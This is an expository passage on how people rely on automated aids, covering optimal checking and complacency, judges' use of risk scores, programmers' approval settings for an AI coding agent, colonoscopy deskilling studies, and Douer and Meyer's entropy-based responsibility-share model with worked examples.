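A person who agrees with a system may have followed it or may have reached the same answer independently. In the worked example, the rational inspector with one second to look agrees with the light on 98% of items but would have agreed on 64% without seeing it, so the light changes about one answer in three. With four seconds, the inspector agrees on 91% of items and would have agreed on about three quarters without seeing the light, so it changes about one answer in six.

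Even agreeing with an aid's mistakes doesn't prove that the aid influenced someone. When Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid failed to report a fault, participants also failed to report it 5% of the time. People working without an aid had a sensitivity of 3.03, which implies that they would miss about 6% of faults if they had no bias towards either answer. So the aid's silence need not have caused any of the shared misses. By contrast, participants followed 35% of false alarms, far more than the 6% or so of working gauges that they would be expected to report as faulty without an aid. Alberdi and colleagues write of "apparent over-reliance", and the word "apparent" is useful because a person who fails to act when a system is silent might also have failed without it.

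Trials without advice show how often people would have agreed with the advice anyway, but only on average. Asking for an answer before showing the advice shows whether a person changed their mind in a particular case, though it can also change how they use the advice, as the radiologists' results suggested. Response times and eye movements can show whether someone had the chance to form their own view, but not whether they did.

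The responsibility share also does not separate agreement from influence. Douer and Meyer define it so that it equals 1 only if the person's choices are statistically independent of the system's output. But choices can be related to the output even if the person never sees it, because a good inspector and a good light respond to the same defects. If the firm covered the light, the inspector with four seconds to look would make every decision alone, yet the share calculated from those decisions and the hidden light's output would be 0.80. For an inspector with perfect eyesight, it would be only 0.54, because their answers would match the light's more often. To find out how much the light contributed, the firm would also need to know what the inspector would have answered without it.

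## What months of use do to checking, habit and skill

Months of working with the light can change what an inspector would have answered without it. The trust equations described earlier do not cover this change, because they model the inspector's attitude and not the inspector's abilities. Inspectors may stop checking the light's answers because checks rarely find a mistake. Following or ignoring the light may become a habit. Inspectors may also get worse at spotting defects from lack of practice.

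### When checking less makes sense

Suppose the inspector can check the light's answer by measuring the item. A measurement is always right and costs one unit, while an undetected mistake costs 100. The light makes no mistakes until it breaks down, which happens without warning about once every N items. It then makes occasional mistakes until a check finds one and someone repairs it.

If the inspector checks a random share s of all items, an average of 1/s − 1 mistakes slip through before a check finds one. The average cost per item is therefore

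cost = s + 100 × (1/s − 1) / N

which is lowest when s = 10 / √N.

| Items between breakdowns | Best share to check | Mistakes that slip through per breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 1 |
| 2,500 | 20% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9 |
| 250,000 | 2% | 49 |

With a breakdown every 10,000 items, the total loss, including harm from missed mistakes, is 0.19 units per item when one item in ten is checked, compared with one unit per item when everything is checked. The best share of items to check is always above zero, because an inspector who never checks would never notice a breakdown.

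Complacency means checking less than is justified by the effort of checking, the harm a missed mistake would do, and the system's record. A long run of unnoticed mistakes doesn't prove complacency, because even an inspector who checks a very reliable indicator light as often as is ideal will miss dozens of mistakes when the light fails.

The inspector also has to estimate N from experience. After a month and 10,000 items without a breakdown, a reasonable guess might be one breakdown per 10,000 items. After six such months, the guess might be one per 60,000, and the best share of items to check would fall from 10% to about 4%. An inspector can therefore check less over several months without being careless.

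In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. Operators monitored an automated system for failures. After about 20 minutes, they were substantially worse at detecting failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

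The second result shows that the operators could detect the failures. Apparently they missed them because other tasks competed for their attention. In the terms of the example, checking takes attention away from those tasks, so someone with nothing else to do should check all the time. Varying reliability also gives people a reason to keep checking, because what they learned ten minutes ago may no longer be true.

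Both results therefore go in the direction we would expect from sensible checking. To show that the operators checked too little, a researcher would have to compare the harm from the missed failures with what the operators gained on their other tasks. The experiment does show that a steady record can mislead a designer, because operators may check a system that fails at a constant rate less than one whose performance varies, even if the two fail equally often.

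### Judges who used the scores less

Outside the laboratory, reliance can fall over the years as well as rise. Kentucky required an assessment of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. For defendants with low or moderate risk, the default was release without monetary bail, but judges could overrule it.

According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommended default. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time. Many defendants denied the default must still have got out by paying bail, because the release rate was much higher than the rate at which judges followed the default.

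The change also faded. Law professor Megan Stevenson studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Drawing on her work, The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and quotes her as saying judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Her remark suggests habit, in which people respond to a familiar situation without thinking again about their reasons. Judges had set bail without the scores before the reform, and The Intercept notes that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised those who ignored them. If the new rule at first made judges stop and think, that effect would fade as the rule became routine.

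But judges could also have had reasons to change their minds. A judge may hear when a released defendant commits a crime, but can't observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Like the operator who hears mostly about an aid's mistakes, the judge would then come to think that advice to release people is worse than it is. Albright, who studied algorithmic bail recommendations, found that they change decisions partly by shifting the decision-maker's incentives, in addition to providing a prediction. If recommendations protect a judge from blame at first but later seem to offer less protection, the judge may follow them less, even if the judge still thinks they are just as accurate.

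Using a score less may sometimes be sensible. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined risk scores in felony sentencing. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending, so judges who used them less were not clearly giving up a benefit.

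Averages also hide large differences between judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges follow release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. The average can therefore fall when some judges retire and others replace them, even if no individual judge changes how often they follow recommendations.

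To identify a habit, a researcher would need to change the reasons for following the advice and see whether behaviour changes too. If a court replaced a poor score with a much better one and told the judges, those who had been weighing the score's quality should follow it more, while those who had been ignoring it out of habit would probably keep ignoring it.

### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

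Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, moved in the opposite direction. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how users' choice changes with experience.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns (stretches of work in response to a message) compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

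The two figures are compatible because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approval off has to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore have gone from checking every action to watching and interrupting when needed.

The interruption rate doesn't show whether people checked enough, because it measures how often they stepped in rather than how many of the agent's mistakes they caught. If experienced users set harder tasks, the agent may make more mistakes per turn, and people could interrupt more often while catching a smaller share. Some interruptions may also have nothing to do with mistakes, for instance when a user thinks of a better approach halfway through.

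Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as trust building steadily, but notes that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences. A user who always wanted automatic approval might need several sessions to find the option. In the data, this would look like growing trust, even though the user's attitude had not changed.

The rise could also come from who keeps using the product. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave and everyone else stays, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The users who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so these users must have averaged more than four sessions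 a day.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that customers come to trust its product, and outsiders can't easily repeat its analysis of private usage data. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the study can't show how one person's supervision changes over hundreds of sessions.

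### Whether doctors get worse without the aid

People's own skill matters most when the system is switched off or wrong. The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

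Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the system turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction.

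Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres.

The main difficulty is that the patients changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for people on the waiting list. Diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted the comparison. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

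After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations that used it, which is also below the 28.4% they found before its introduction. Detection may have fallen both with and without AI because the later patients had fewer adenomas. It could also have fallen because doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and AI made up for only part of the loss.

The study also has no figures for withdrawal time, the period in which a doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the camera out. If doctors spent less time on this inspection after AI arrived, the shorter decision time could have lowered detection without any loss of skill.

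Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue similarly that the doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons other than AI. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without it. They also cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marks might search less thoroughly without them, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill.

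In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying interpretation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. That may describe some work well, but doctors in the Polish study still had to find adenomas on days without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as generating a hypothesis and call for rigorous trials.

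A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

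| Doctors | Measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either Norwegian group. The less experienced doctors did better while AI was on, but the trial gave no clear sign that they kept the improvement.

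The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of detection runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall would mean a detection rate of about 23%, roughly five points lower than before, so the result is compatible with a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and a doctor who searches less carefully might miss mainly the small ones. That would fit the Polish study, in which the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

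Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians finished with a long period without it. If the Norwegians had learned to wait for the AI's marks, that period gave them time to return to a full search.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 examinations after matching similar patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

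A letter published the following year, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the study matched patients rather than randomising them, and invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps. The twofold difference may therefore mean that more patients with cancer happened to go to the rooms without AI.

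The evidence for lost skill is suggestive at most. Sánchez (2026) reached a similar judgement about the Polish result in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that did not include the Norwegian trial. The stronger finding is that exposure had no consistent effect on unaided detection across three months, three phases and three years.

### Following the same people for longer

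The less experienced Norwegian doctors show why researchers need to follow individuals. As a group, their detection rate was 4.4 percentage points higher after the period with AI than before it, but only two of the seven doctors had a higher rate. The group's rate rose largely because doctors who already found many polyps did a larger share of the examinations after the AI period. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappeared.

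Their trial still had no doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it couldn't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI devices with facilities that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the devices were available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. The study measured the benefit of having the devices, but not how well doctors could do without them. Switching the devices off on randomly chosen days would have tested both.

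Software may also improve while people are getting used to it. The Decoder gives product improvements, growing trust and more ambitious tasks as possible reasons why Claude Code came to work for longer without human input. Someone who checks a better agent less often may still be checking the right amount. Researchers could keep a random group of users on an older version, or plant known mistakes and count how many of them users catch. To separate habit from skill, they could switch the aid off for several weeks. If performance recovered within days and without training, people had probably changed how they searched rather than lost the ability to search.

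Such studies are rare partly because they need many decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a researcher needs about 820 examinations before the change and as many after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 unaided examinations each in the three months before AI arrived. At that rate, showing a loss of this size in a single doctor would take about ten years, and the hospital would probably have replaced the AI system long before then.

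## Measuring the human share of an outcome when time is left out

Skill, habit and checking all affect how much an inspector contributes to a decision. To track how that contribution changes, a firm first needs a way to measure it for an inspector who stays the same. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model provides such a measure, the responsibility share, which depends on how well someone who knew only the light's colour could predict what happens to each item.

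### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If an inspector rejects a fraction p of all items and accepts the rest, the entropy of the outcome Z, in bits, is

H(Z) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If an inspector rejects half of the items, the decisions have an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and the next decision can't be predicted better than by tossing a coin. If the inspector rejects one item in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because a guess of "accept" is usually right. If the inspector never rejects anything, the entropy is zero.

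Conditional entropy, written H(Z|Y), is the average uncertainty about the inspector's decision Z that remains once we know the system's output Y, here the colour of the light. Suppose the light is red for half of the items, and the inspector rejects 90% of items after red and 10% after green. Overall the inspector rejects half of the items, so H(Z) is one bit. But anyone who sees the colour can guess the decision correctly nine times in ten, so only 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

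The responsibility share is the ratio of the two:

Resp = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

In this example, the human share is 47%. The share is zero if the light's colour completely determines the outcome, and 100% if the outcome is statistically independent of the colour. Values in between do not equal the percentage of decisions in which the inspector goes against the light.

| Departures from the light | Responsibility share |
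|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |

An inspector's first few departures from what the light indicates raise the human share most, because without them the light's colour would make the outcome certain. An inspector who always did the opposite of what the light indicated would have a share of zero, since the colour would still determine every outcome.

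In Douer and Meyer's general model, Y stands for everything the automation measures, infers and selects, and Z stands for the action finally taken, which the automation may partly control. Here the inspector makes the final decision, so Z is that decision. The human share is an average over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops separate measures for single past events.

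### How ability changes the share

To predict the human share, Douer and Meyer assume a rational person who knows how good the system is and values each outcome as its designers do. They also assume that the person and the system observe different properties of the item, so their errors are unrelated.

Under these assumptions, the even light described earlier, with a sensitivity of 2.3, leaves little for an inspector with a sensitivity of 1 to contribute. The light is red for 42.5% of items. Using the best cutoffs, the inspector accepts 1.9% of items after red and rejects 1.3% after green. The remaining uncertainty is

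H(Z|Y) = 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.101 = 0.116 bits

The inspector rejects 42% of items overall, which gives an H(Z) of 0.983 bits and a human share of 12%. Adding the inspector raises accuracy only slightly, from 87.5% for the light alone to about 87.8% for the two together.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share falls as the system's sensitivity rises, because a more accurate output justifies more extreme cutoffs. The share rises with the person's own sensitivity, because higher sensitivity brings the two cutoffs closer together. In their main numerical example, the operator of a weapon system decides whether to engage an object that may be a target. The operator's share drops below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple.

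When the operator and the system have equal sensitivity, the human share depends on how high that sensitivity is. In the same example, the share is 40% to 60% when both sensitivities are high and 60% to 80% when both are low. A weak system adds little to what the operator knows, so even an operator with poor evidence has reason to rely mainly on that evidence.

The human share approaches 100% as the system becomes useless, but not as the person becomes perfect while the system stays good. With 40% of items defective, an inspector who never made a mistake would have a share of only 55% with the even light. Douer and Meyer also conclude that the share approaches 100% when the person's sensitivity is far above the system's, but their proof assumes that the decisions of an inspector who uses only their own evidence are independent of the light. The example of the covered light showed that those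 decisions are still related to the light.

The operator's share of the outcome can rise when their goals differ from the system's, even if the system is much better than they are, because a rational operator gives less weight to advice that reflects someone else's priorities. When the system was three times as sensitive as the operator and both required similarly strong evidence before engaging, the operator's share was below 10%. It rose to between 40% and 50% when one required evidence more than ten times as strong as the other did.

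### An operator with a share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of the factory's 30 milk containers has a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a container as empty while it still holds milk. Pressing the button then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels.

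The operator can check first by walking to the container, climbing a ladder and looking inside. This takes about 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right. Each container empties almost five times a day, so 99.975% of alerts are right. Operators estimated that about nine times in ten they could tell from memory whether a container was empty.

Even when an operator believes the container is full, the chance that it really is full is only about 0.2%. Pressing the button therefore costs about 11 shekels on average in ruined milk, while checking costs about 748. The best policy is to press the button after every alert. The alert then completely determines what the operator does, and the operator's share is zero.

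Douer and colleagues asked five people at a factory about a case in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker assigned that operator far more.

Some of that blame may have been hindsight, but several of the critics also thought the operator should have called to ask, since the supervisor in the story had filled the container only half an hour earlier. The model left out that option and included only pressing the button or climbing the ladder. By the same figures, a call would be worth making whenever the operator doubted the alert, as long as it cost less than about 11 shekels' worth of time. An operator who made such calls would have a share above zero, so the result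 depends on which actions the analyst includes.

### Predicted and measured shares

Douer and Meyer used the inspection experiments described at the start to compare the predicted shares with what people did. In the first experiment, 60 students worked with two lights, one with a sensitivity of 1 and the other 2.3, for 100 trials each. The rectangles gave half of the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half a sensitivity of 2.3.

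| Student's sensitivity | Light's sensitivity | Optimal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

As the model predicts, students contributed less when the light was better and more when their own evidence was better. The light's quality had the larger effect. The prediction was far off only for students with weak evidence and a good light, who contributed almost four times the optimal share.

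The second experiment repeated that condition with 30 other students and found almost the same result, a measured share of 43% against an optimum of 12%. The students' extra departures from the light explain most of the gap. Because the share rises steeply at first, about eight extra departures per 100 items are enough to raise it from 12% to about 47%.

With the light that leaned towards red, the optimal human share was 73% and the measured share was 85%. About 80% of its signals were red, and red signals were unreliable, so students had to sort most of the items themselves.

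The leaning light also shows why a high human share is a doubtful goal for a designer. Students contributed more with it than with the even light because it gave them less help. Replacing the even light with the leaning one would raise the optimal human share from 12% to 73%, but lower the best possible combined sensitivity of student and light from 2.3 to 1.4. The students' actual combined sensitivity was 2.0 with the even light and 1.0 with the leaning one.

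Douer and Meyer argue that the share has an advantage over the gap between cutoffs because it accounts for how often each colour appears. With the leaning light, the gap was 0.7, far below its best value of 5.0, mainly because of what students did after green. Since green was the rarer colour, their share was much closer to its best value. But a single share can also hide an error that follows a rare colour, and that error may still do harm.

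Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the optimal ones. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the model can predict behaviour as well as prescribe it. But the measured share rose by only about six percentage points when the optimal share rose by ten, a gap that the correlation does not measure. To predict how much people will contribute when a system is much better than they are, an analyst would have to correct for people's tendency to give the system too little weight.

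Students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Those with weak evidence gave an average of 4.3 with the weaker light and 2.5 with the better one. Douer and Meyer rescaled the ratings and the measured shares before comparing them, and conclude that students judged their contribution quite accurately. Because of the rescaling, the comparison shows that students knew when they were contributing more or less, but not whether they knew how much. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the light was than on their measured share.

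### Advising and deciding

The same system can advise a person or make decisions under a person's supervision. A weapon might fire only if the operator approves, or fire unless the operator stops it. If time plays no part, the original model gives the operator the same share in both cases, because the operator has the same information and can produce the same outcomes.

In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer (2025) had 400 participants perform a signal detection task with automation that either advised them or made the decisions while they supervised. Participants tended to contribute less when they supervised. Saad and Meyer adapted the model to account for the automation's role, and its predictions generally agreed with what participants did.

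A firm could therefore change an inspector's actual contribution by changing the job description, even if the light, the items and the inspector's eyesight stayed the same. For example, calling the inspector a supervisor could reduce their influence over which items get through.

### How the experiments kept time out

Douer and Meyer designed the inspection task so that neither time pressure nor learning should affect the results. Students had 30 seconds for each rectangle, far more than anyone would need, and the light came on as each rectangle appeared, so they did not have to wait for it.

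To limit the effects of experience, Douer and Meyer divided the 100 trials with each light into two blocks. They told students that the first 50 trials were mainly for learning and that only their score in the next 50 would count. They considered the first block long enough for learning to finish and the second short enough to avoid fatigue. Students also found out after every trial whether they had been right.

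These precautions were necessary because the formula assumes that the probabilities do not change (stationarity) and that a long enough record of one inspector's work reveals them (ergodicity). Entropy describes a single set of probabilities, but data from an inspector whose behavior changes mix several sets together.

The inspector went against the light's advice in 10% of decisions in the first month and 2% in the sixth. If the light gives each of its two signals equally often, the human share of the outcome is about 47% in the first month and 14% in the sixth. Pooling equal numbers of decisions from the two months gives a share of 33%.

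Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times, which requires choosing how many decisions to include each time. In a set of 50, one departure from the light raises the share from zero to about 12%, and a second can raise it to about 25%. A firm would need roughly 1,000 decisions to estimate a true share of 12% to within about five percentage points. A busy inspector might make that many in a day, but a doctor could need years, during which the share might well change. Saad and Meyer (2023) instead modelled the changes directly in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*.

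### Random behaviour counted as contribution

Even with plenty of data from a stable inspector, the share counts every departure from the light as the inspector's contribution, whether the inspector saw something important or clicked the wrong button. Douer and Meyer's model allows for imprecise observations but assumes no internal noise or loss of information within the combined system, so it attributes to the person any uncertainty that the automation does not explain.

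Five inspectors who all work with the even light illustrate the consequences. The second and third have a sensitivity of 1, and the other three never look at the items.

| How the inspector decides | Departs from the light | Share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the light | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Uses the best cutoffs | 2% | 12% | 87.8% |
| Uses the students' average cutoffs | 10% | 47% | 85.5% |
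| Departs from the light at random | 10% | 47% | 80.0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% | 50.0% |

The inspector who departs from the advice at random has the same share as one who uses the students' cutoffs, but makes over a third more mistakes. The inspector who tosses a coin has full responsibility but contributes nothing useful.

These results are defensible if the question is purely causal. An inspector who tosses a coin and lets a dangerous item through did cause that outcome, and most people would blame them more than if they had used their judgment. But this defence does not cover the effects of a sticking button or a faulty display, which the formula would also count as the inspector's contribution. Nor does it support using the share to measure "meaningful human control", as Douer and Meyer propose, because people who call for such control want someone to exercise judgment, and the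 share can be high without it.

Some randomness probably affected the students' results as well. Students with a sensitivity of 2.3 gave the weaker light the right weight on average, since the gap between their cutoffs was the ideal 0.7. But their combined sensitivity was 2.1, when it could have been 2.3. Inconsistent judgments from one rectangle to the next could explain the loss.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of contribution if they also recorded the evidence E that the person saw, such as the length of each rectangle:

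H(Z|Y) = [H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Y,E)] + H(Z|Y,E)

The bracketed part is the uncertainty that the evidence explains, and the last term is the uncertainty that neither the evidence nor the light explains. The bracketed part is zero for the inspector who departs from the light at random, and the last term is zero for one who applies fixed cutoffs perfectly. The computer set the length of every rectangle in Douer and Meyer's experiments, so their data should allow this calculation. In a factory, where nobody may know exactly what the inspector noticed, a firm could present some items twice with the same light and count how often the inspector's answer changed.

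## Putting decision time and changing trust into the responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer left decision time out of the ResQu model when they published it in 2020, but they suggested how later work could include it. Researchers would measure how fast information passes through the person as well as how much, and would add a limit on how much a person can handle. They repeated the suggestion in 2023 in almost the same words. Neither paper turns it into a formula, and the simplest formula would leave the responsibility measure unchanged.

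### Information per second

A transmission rate is the amount of information passed on divided by the time taken. An inspector who judges one item per second and rejects half of them produces one bit of decisions per second, even if they decide by tossing a coin. The decisions carry information about the items at a much lower rate. In the earlier example, half of the items are defective and an unaided inspector classifies 69% of all items correctly after a one-second look. Learning the decision reduces uncertainty about the item from one bit to 0.89 bits, so the decision carries 0.11 bits.

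| Time per item | 1 second | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the item in an unaided decision | 0.11 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Same, per second | 0.11 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Uncertainty about an aided decision once the light is known | 0.12 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Same, per hour of work | 418 bits | 499 bits | 378 bits |

The last two rows assume the even light described earlier and an inspector who uses it as well as possible. The inspector contributes most to a single item with four seconds to look, but contributes most over an hour with two seconds per item, because that allows twice as many items to be inspected. The hourly rate is therefore useful for planning a shift, but a customer injured by a defective item will care about the decision on that item.

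Rates also leave the responsibility share exactly as it was. If each decision takes T seconds, then

[H(Z|Y) / T] / [H(Z) / T] = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

and the time cancels out. Time can change the share only by changing what the inspector decides, so the model needs something that links the two. A limit on the inspector's capacity is one candidate.

### A limit on what a person can pass on

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Here it is measured in bits per second, and the channel runs from what is visible on the item to the inspector's answer.

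*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister that put human capacity at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and remembering. The rate for typing depends on how many characters a person produces per second and how unpredictable they are. Pressing a key harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites the same researchers' estimate that the senses take in nearly a billion bits per second. It also notes an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement.

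Even if the figure is right, it would not constrain the inspector. Accepting or rejecting an item conveys at most one bit, which would take a person a tenth of a second at that rate. The inspector in the example conveys only 0.11 bits in one second because the evidence is poor, not because choosing between two buttons is slow. A useful limit would have to come from measurements of the task.

With such a limit, the two parts of Douer and Meyer's suggestion could fit together as follows. Suppose the inspector can pass on at most C bits per second. The previous section split the uncertainty left by the light into a part explained by the evidence E and a part that is noise. The part explained by the evidence cannot exceed C × T, so

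[H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Y,E)] / H(Z) ≤ C × T / H(Z)

If C is 0.1 bits per second and the inspector rejects half of the items, the evidence can account for a share of at most 10% after one second and 40% after four. This limit does not apply to noise, because an inspector can guess without any information from the item. A measure that included a capacity limit but still counted noise would let a hurried inspector exceed the limit by answering at random.

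Nobody seems to have published a responsibility measure of this kind, though other researchers have used the same ideas for different purposes. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats a person who gives feedback on an AI system as a channel of limited capacity, and examines how much of what people want can get through it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who see an AI's advice and then decide how much effort to put into gathering more information. Even if they make the best trade-off between decision quality and effort, they can make a worse decision with the advice than without it. An inspector's sensitivity may therefore depend on the light, whereas the ResQu calculation of the responsibility share treats it as a fixed property of the inspector.

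People with limited capacity may also discard some information. *Integrating Semantic Communication and Human Decision-Making into an End-to-End Sensing-Decision Framework* (2024) describes the "take-the-best" rule, in which people consult the most reliable cue first and stop as soon as it favours one option. An inspector who followed this rule would copy the light whenever it was more accurate than their own eyes, and ignore it otherwise. With the growth in sensitivity assumed earlier, the inspector's eyes would become more accurate than the light after about 5.3 seconds. The responsibility share would then jump from zero to 76%, even though the inspector's sensitivity had barely changed at that moment. The effect of time on the share therefore depends on how people combine their own evidence with the advice.

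### More time to look

The following three illustrations apply Douer and Meyer's formulas to invented numbers, with one change at a time: more time to look, a better understanding of the light, and hasty answers. In all three, half of the items are defective, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the light has a sensitivity of 2.3.

The light is right with probability r = Φ(2.3 / 2) = 0.875, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the inspector knows this, the logarithm of the odds that the light is right is

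L = ln(0.875 / 0.125) = 1.95

and the inspector's best cutoffs are −L/d' after red and +L/d' after green. The inspector then departs from the light on a proportion q of all items:

q = r × Φ(−L/d' − d'/2) + (1 − r) × Φ(−L/d' + d'/2)

The first term covers items on which the light is right, and the last covers items on which it is wrong. Because the two kinds of item and the two kinds of mistake are balanced, the inspector rejects half of all items and H(Z) is one bit. The responsibility share is then simply

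Resp = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

After one second, the inspector has a sensitivity of 1, which gives

q = 0.875 × 0.007 + 0.125 × 0.074 = 0.016

and a share of 12%. After four seconds, with a sensitivity of 2,

q = 0.875 × 0.024 + 0.125 × 0.511 = 0.085

and the share is 42%. The percentage of correct decisions rises from 87.8% to 91.8%. Three extra seconds therefore more than triple the inspector's share and also improve the outcome, since most of the new departures correct a mistake by the light.

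Tiredness can have the opposite effect to a longer look. If an inspector's sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 late in a shift, their share of responsibility falls from 42% to 12%, even if the belt moves at the same speed.

### The Responsibility Cliff

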